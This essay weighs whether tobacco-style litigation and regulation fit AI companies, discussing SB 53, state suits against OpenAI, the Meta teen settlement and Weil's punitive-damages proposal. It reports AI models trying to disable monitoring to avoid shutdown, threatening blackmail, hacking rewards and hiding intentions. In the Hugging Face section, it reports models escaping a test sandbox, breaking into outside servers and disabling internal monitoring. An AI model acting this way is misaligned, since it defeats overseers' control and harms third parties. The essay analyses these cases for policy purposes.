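California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made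 in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

A law like SB 53 would have made the Frank Statement risky to publish in 1954 only if it had covered the harm from smoking, and SB 53 defines harm narrowly. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Smoking deaths would not qualify because they don't result from a single incident. In their report, Bommasani and colleagues also stressed that disclosure is not enough without independent checks, but legislators removed the bill's requirement for outside audits to meet objections. They also made companies' assessments of the risks from internally used models confidential.

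### What AI companies know and say

AI companies hold information that the public lacks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone". Both companies controlled what outsiders learned, but neither episode shows a company privately accepting that its product causes a serious harm while publicly denying it.

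AI companies' public statements about the largest risks have been almost the opposite of the tobacco companies'. In 2023 the heads of several major AI companies and hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The companies also publish embarrassing test results. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of tests in which it expected to be shut down. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 model threatened to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario.

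OpenAI has also published research, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, in which advanced models exploited loopholes to earn rewards without doing a task as intended. The research also found that monitoring a model's written reasoning during training may teach the model to hide its intentions. The Council for Tobacco Research probably would not have published comparable findings about cigarettes.

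With this kind of disclosure, the company still decides what to release and when, and Microsoft chose not to explain Bing Chat's behaviour. A company may openly report how its models behave in tests while disclosing less about how they affect its customers.

There is also little sign of coordinated denial by AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the tobacco research council to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found in 2016 to study good practice. The human rights group Access Now left the partnership because it saw no evidence that membership had changed the companies' attitudes. Its criticism supports the complaint that the partnership lends the companies respectability, but does not show that they agreed to mislead anyone. The industry has not taken a common position either. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology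 industry group, opposed it.

### Industry money and calls for more evidence

Technology companies' research funding looks more like the tobacco companies'. Using data up to 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether computer science faculty at four leading universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto) had received funding from 14 large technology companies.

| Faculty whose funding history was known | Received direct funding | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
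|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Published on AI ethics or fairness | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure excludes 16 ethics researchers whose histories were unknown. When they are included, the share with a confirmed tie is 65% of the full group of 49. A summer internship years earlier counts as a tie. The researchers also came from elite departments, which may attract more company money than others. Using a later and different measure, Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

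Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can shift which questions researchers ask without anyone planning it. They do not claim that technology companies intend to corrupt research, and they point out that we know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits uncovered their files. Their argument is plausible, but it describes a conflict of interest. The tobacco council went further and rejected proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous. By contrast, much of the published evidence that AI models can deceive their developers comes from the developers' own researchers.

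Casper and colleagues liken the argument that governments should wait for better evidence before regulating AI to earlier arguments about tobacco. They quote a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 alongside 1965 testimony on tobacco, and ask readers to guess which is which. The witness in 1965, a cancer doctor, opposed acting without "reasonably positive evidence". The members of Congress complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

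These calls for more evidence do resemble the tobacco companies', but people who sincerely think the evidence is weak would use the same words. The tobacco companies were dishonest because they already had the evidence they were asking for. Casper and colleagues do not show that the people they quote have such evidence. Their stronger complaint is that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that the article did not list. One was Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the California report and co-founded the AI company World Labs.

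Casper and colleagues want early rules that force companies to produce evidence, because a government that waits for proof may never get it from companies with no duty to look for it. The California report took a similar view of transparency, recommending it even where the link between AI and a particular harm remains uncertain.

### Warnings as evidence of knowledge

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, uses the industry's candour as evidence against it. Florida filed the suit on 1 June 2026, and no court has tested its allegations. The *Complaint* alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it was dangerous. To support the case against Altman personally, it cites a February 2015 blog post in which he warned that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity simply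 because it was pursuing some other goal and did not care about people.

In a tobacco case, lawyers proved what the companies knew with documents they had hidden. Florida is using a post that Altman published himself, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding. The post may help show that he recognised serious risks and went ahead, which matters if the state has to prove recklessness, but it is poor evidence of concealment. It also concerns a machine that did not exist, so it reveals little about whether OpenAI knew that a chatbot might encourage a suicidal teenager.

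For harms of that kind, the complaint relies mainly on press reports, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. It also quotes some private writing by OpenAI executives that came out in a 2026 trial between Elon Musk and the company. In 2017, while OpenAI was publicly a charity, they discussed turning it into a profit-making business. That is a gap between private and public statements, but it concerns money. The comparison with tobacco would become much closer if discovery in the Florida case produced internal warnings about vulnerable users from the same period as advertisements promising safety.

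Some critics of the industry see its warnings about extinction as a kind of marketing. They argue that the warnings make the product sound powerful, draw attention away from present harms and invite rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models.

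A warning can be both sincere and useful to the person giving it, so outsiders cannot easily determine the motive. Anthropic backed SB 53 even though the bill's heaviest duties fall on the largest companies, which is some evidence against the claim about competition. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, also used the companies' own reports of growing risks to argue for regulating them. The claim about distraction is harder to dismiss, because a company can warn frankly about extinction and still mislead parents about a chatbot, which is in effect what Florida alleges.

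If plaintiffs can use a company's public warnings as admissions, its lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them. SB 53 limits this effect for catastrophic risks by requiring large developers to publish their assessments of those risks, even if plaintiffs might use them.

### Whistleblowers at AI companies

AI companies have also used contracts to discourage former staff from speaking. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise. Wigand faced a similar threat, although his agreement covered company secrets rather than criticism in general.

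In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risk-related concerns. The signatories noted that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links SB 53 to concerns raised by employees of these two companies.

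SB 53 closes part of this gap. It protects employees who report that a developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, if they reasonably believe it does, even if the developer has broken no law. Companies may not use contracts to block such reports, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the internal channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights but finds the protections inadequate overall.

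California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law does not mention journalists. A head of research at an AI company, the equivalent of Wigand, might be protected if he went to the attorney general, but not if he gave a television interview. These provisions would not have protected Williams, because he worked for an outside law firm and legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it. The state's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report suspected violations of the law.

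Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would prohibit retaliation against AI whistleblowers nationwide.

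## Whether the tobacco model works against AI companies

State attorneys general have already used the MSA's approach against a technology company. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge in California entered a consent judgment between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the attorneys general of about 50 states and territories. They had accused Meta of designing its apps to keep teenagers hooked and of lying about the risks. States are now suing AI companies on similar grounds.

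### The Meta settlement

Meta had already lost in New Mexico, which sued separately. In March 2026 a jury there ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the dangers to children, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. In August a court there ordered it to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm. The multistate case went to trial on 18 August. Meta settled the following week and, like the tobacco companies, admitted no wrongdoing.

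Some terms depend on whether Meta's rivals TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules. The table draws on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

| Term | From the start | If the three rivals accept equivalent rules |
|---|---|---|
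| Payments to the states over ten years | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can lift the time limits. The daily limit excludes messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes, so a teenager who reaches it can keep watching long videos. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts. Within a year, it must be able to tell teenagers from adults within set error rates. For example, if it uses commercially available methods, it may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults.

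Meta and a committee of attorneys general will together choose an independent auditor, who will have access to the company's staff, systems and data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The public will see only summaries. The MSA had no such auditor, but it required the tobacco companies to put their internal documents online for anyone to read.

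Meta's guaranteed payments come to about $1.17 billion a year, which the marketing news site PPC Land puts at under half of one per cent of Meta's advertising revenue. The amount is fixed, unlike the MSA's charge on each pack, so the states receive no more money if teenagers spend more time on Instagram. The agreement repeats the MSA's weak control over how states spend the money. It lists uses such as crisis lines and after-school programmes, but mostly does not require them.

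The clause on rivals reverses the incentives of the MSA, under which the states could lose money if outsiders took sales from the signatories. Under the Meta agreement, the states earn about $5 billion more if they bring the outsiders under the same rules through settlements, legislation or voluntary commitments that an auditor verifies. A state that does not do this within ten years loses the extra money.

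Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the terms, even though Meta would owe more if they did. Meta may worry less about the extra payment than about restricting its own teenage users while rivals do not. TikTok and YouTube could still refuse, and even if they accept, a popular new app could undo the arrangement.

The settlement leaves individuals and school districts free to sue Meta, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The MSA likewise left smokers free to sue.

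### The suits against AI companies

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, accusing it of endangering children and misleading families about the risk. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Later that month, 42 attorneys general formed a coalition to investigate OpenAI, and New York subpoenaed the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tech Jack Solutions.

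On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text. Texas followed later that month, and California in November.

Most of these are consumer-protection suits, in which states enforce their laws against unfair or deceptive business practices and usually seek a penalty for each violation. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

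Besides deception, the Florida Attorney General pleads negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer law.

Recoupment, the theory that brought the tobacco companies to negotiate, has played little part in the AI cases so far. Florida comes closest, alleging that the nuisance has imposed "severe economic costs" on the state and asking for money in return, but it does not ask OpenAI to repay a particular medical bill, as Mississippi did with the tobacco companies. Consumer-protection claims are easier to prove because the state must show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, but not how much illness they caused.

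OpenAI responded to Florida's lawsuit by saying it had built protections for minors into its products. These include a tool that predicts a user's age, a more protective version for anyone whose age is uncertain, and parental controls, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Florida alleges that the protections are inadequate.

No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true. In September a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling matters because Florida pleaded only state-law claims and asked for a jury. Separate cases in many state courts also expose OpenAI to the kind of pressure the tobacco companies faced before 1998.

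The number of private suits has grown even faster. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) describes seven suits that the project and another group filed on one day in November 2025 over suicides and delusions. By June 2026, people had filed more than 20 suits against OpenAI. In September, victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 more, alleging that ChatGPT had induced the shooter to attack. The shooting killed eight people, according to the victims' law firm, Edelson (2026).

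### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

By the 1990s, researchers had studied smoking and lung cancer for four decades, and the states could estimate smoking's share of their medical spending. Nobody has a comparable estimate for chatbots. Suicide and psychosis have many causes, and people already in distress may use chatbots more, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would be weak evidence that chatbots cause either. Florida's claims that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers need evidence about whole populations, and OpenAI will probably challenge them on this point.

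An individual case against an AI company may be easier to prove than a smoker's case was, because a chat log records what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied. Rose Cipollone had no comparable record of what cigarettes did to her lungs. A log can show whether the chatbot discouraged a suicidal person or helped with a plan, but it can't establish that the person would otherwise have lived, so a jury still has to judge that from the rest of the evidence.

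Unlike the states that sued the tobacco companies, AI plaintiffs currently have stronger evidence of individual harm than statistical evidence, which favours private suits and consumer-protection claims over suits to recoup public costs. The assumption-of-risk defence helps AI companies less than it helped cigarette makers, because children are less able to accept a danger knowingly and the victims of a shooting linked to a chatbot did not choose to use it.

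### Useful products and free speech

Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, and their makers could not produce a safe version, whereas chatbots help people write, study and program computers. The difference matters in a defective design claim because a court may weigh a product's risks against its benefits. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's risks outweigh its benefits, partly because OpenAI's leaders have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but a jury may find it hard to apply that warning to a product people use for homework.

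Florida argues more persuasively that OpenAI could have removed the harmful features and tested more thoroughly while still selling a chatbot. If so, a court can find the design defective without deciding whether chatbots as a whole do more harm than good. The Meta settlement similarly restricted features and hours of use while leaving the apps on the market.

AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* describes only one such ruling.

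Social media companies have another defence in Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It seems to fit chatbots less well, because a chatbot writes its own replies. Appeals courts have not decided the question, so The Next Web's conclusion that AI companies cannot use the defence is too strong. The defence would be harder to rule out for a chatbot that repeats text from a website or a user than for one that composes advice itself.

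A settlement could avoid some of these questions. The tobacco companies agreed to give up billboard advertising, though the Supreme Court later prevented Massachusetts from restricting it by law. Meta has now accepted limits on how its apps work. An AI company could likewise agree to restrict what its chatbot says to teenagers, even if a state law with the same terms might violate the First Amendment.

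### Who would pay

The cigarette makers passed most of the MSA's cost on to smokers, many of whom were addicted and kept buying. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) points out that most social media platforms are free, so they have no price to raise. OpenAI charges for some versions of ChatGPT and could raise those prices, but subscribers can switch to competitors more easily than smokers could quit.

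The tobacco companies were profitable enough to promise payments indefinitely, but smaller AI companies may not survive long enough to pay. Character.AI has entered bankruptcy, which halts most private suits against a company. A state can usually continue a case to protect the public, but it generally has to wait with the other creditors to collect any penalty it wins.

Freely downloadable models are a harder problem. Once a developer has released one, anyone can run a copy without paying or telling the developer. The escrow laws charged small cigarette makers for each sale, but a free model has no sales to charge for, and its developer may be abroad. Strict terms for OpenAI alone could therefore move some users to models with fewer protections.

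The Meta agreement is a partial answer, because fixed payments from a rich company do not require a charge on each use. States could also pursue businesses that build products from free models and sell them to the public, but neither approach would reach a person running a model at home.

### Harm too large to compensate

By the time of the MSA, smoking had been killing Americans for decades. The AI suits have come sooner. Florida sued less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the Meta settlement is a warning to AI developers that they will not have "5-7 years" to work out how to protect children.

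Even a fast lawsuit comes too late if the harm is a catastrophe. A company cannot pay for damage worth many times its own value, and if it expects bankruptcy to limit what it owes, the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful.

In 2024, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly. The award would reflect the harm that could have happened as well as the harm that did.

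Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion in damage, and a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $10 million. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million, but no court could collect the $10 trillion afterwards. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer faces an extra expected cost of $10 million (1% of $1 billion), which gives it a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe.

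Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance so they could pay large awards. Insurers would examine a model before covering it, and a developer that could not find affordable coverage would have to make the model safer or not release it.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were one in 100,000, the award would have to be $10 billion, and nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably. Insurers have the same problem because they usually set premiums from past claims. California also forbids insurers to cover punitive damages, so its legislature would have to change the law before insurers could cover the awards in the proposal.

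The US Constitution may limit the awards too. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, while the award in the example is a hundred times larger. In a 2007 case against Philip Morris, it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. A 1993 decision gives Weil's approach some support. The Court upheld a very large award partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme might have caused. But that harm would have fallen on the party that sued, whereas a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the lawsuit.

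### The Hugging Face intrusion

An accident in July 2026 was close to what Weil had in mind. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. The models escaped to the internet and, according to OpenAI's account in KQED, reasoned that the AI company Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They broke into its servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

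Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the FBI. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of attorneys general wrote that OpenAI did not know its models had escaped until then. They also cited press reports of earlier warning signs, including an agent that had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

Hugging Face could easily prove causation in a lawsuit, since OpenAI has said that its models were responsible. Ordinary damages would cover only what the intrusion cost Hugging Face. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also have to estimate how likely a similar escape was to cause a disaster. Hugging Face could point out that the models chose their own target and that OpenAI failed to notice. OpenAI could answer that it had told the models to hack as part of a test, and that Hugging Face's defences stopped them. The evidence supports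 an award larger than Hugging Face's losses, but not any particular figure.

California has chosen a different method. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

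OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that AI agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

California's approach suits catastrophic risk better than a claim for damages, because a court can order a company to reduce a danger before it causes mass harm. The judge does not have to estimate damages for a disaster that has not happened, but may have to decide how a company should test advanced AI, a subject on which courts have little expertise. The Meta settlement handled a similar problem with an outside auditor.

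Courts may also reject the nuisance claim. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend public nuisance law to the manufacture and sale of a lawful product. That ruling does not bind California courts, and the Hugging Face intrusion looks more like a traditional nuisance than a product sale does, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing.

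### A federal bargain

Only Congress could have given the tobacco companies the protection from private suits that they sought in 1997, and only Congress could give AI companies that protection today. Proposals for federal AI law differ in whether they would displace state AI statutes, damages suits, or both.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The ban would have blocked laws such as California's SB 53, but it exempted general laws that treat AI like other products, so most negligence and product-liability suits would probably have survived. Unlike the tobacco bargain, the ban imposed no safety duties on companies in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill.

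President Trump revived the idea in an executive order that December. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them, though not those on child safety. A president cannot cancel a state's damages law by executive order, so the suits against OpenAI could continue.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, is closer to the 1997 bargain because it offers developers immunity from some damages suits in exchange for publishing information about how their models work and where they fail. The immunity would cover some suits over mistakes that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the products, but not a suit against OpenAI by parents whose child had used ChatGPT at home. The tobacco companies had also offered hundreds of billions of dollars, while the RISE Act asks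 mainly for disclosure.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach in their AI LEAD Act of September 2025. The bill would let individuals and attorneys general sue AI developers under federal product-liability law, while allowing states to keep stronger protections. AI companies would gain a common federal standard but no immunity. In this respect, the bill resembles the 1998 tobacco bill after Congress removed the legal protection the companies wanted.

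The wording of any preemption clause will matter as much as its purpose. In *Cipollone*, the Supreme Court found that a ban on state "requirements" displaced some damages claims as well as state statutes. In a 2002 case about boat safety, it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" did not displace damages claims. A federal AI law that does not expressly protect private suits could therefore end them, even if its supporters had promised to leave them alone.

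Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
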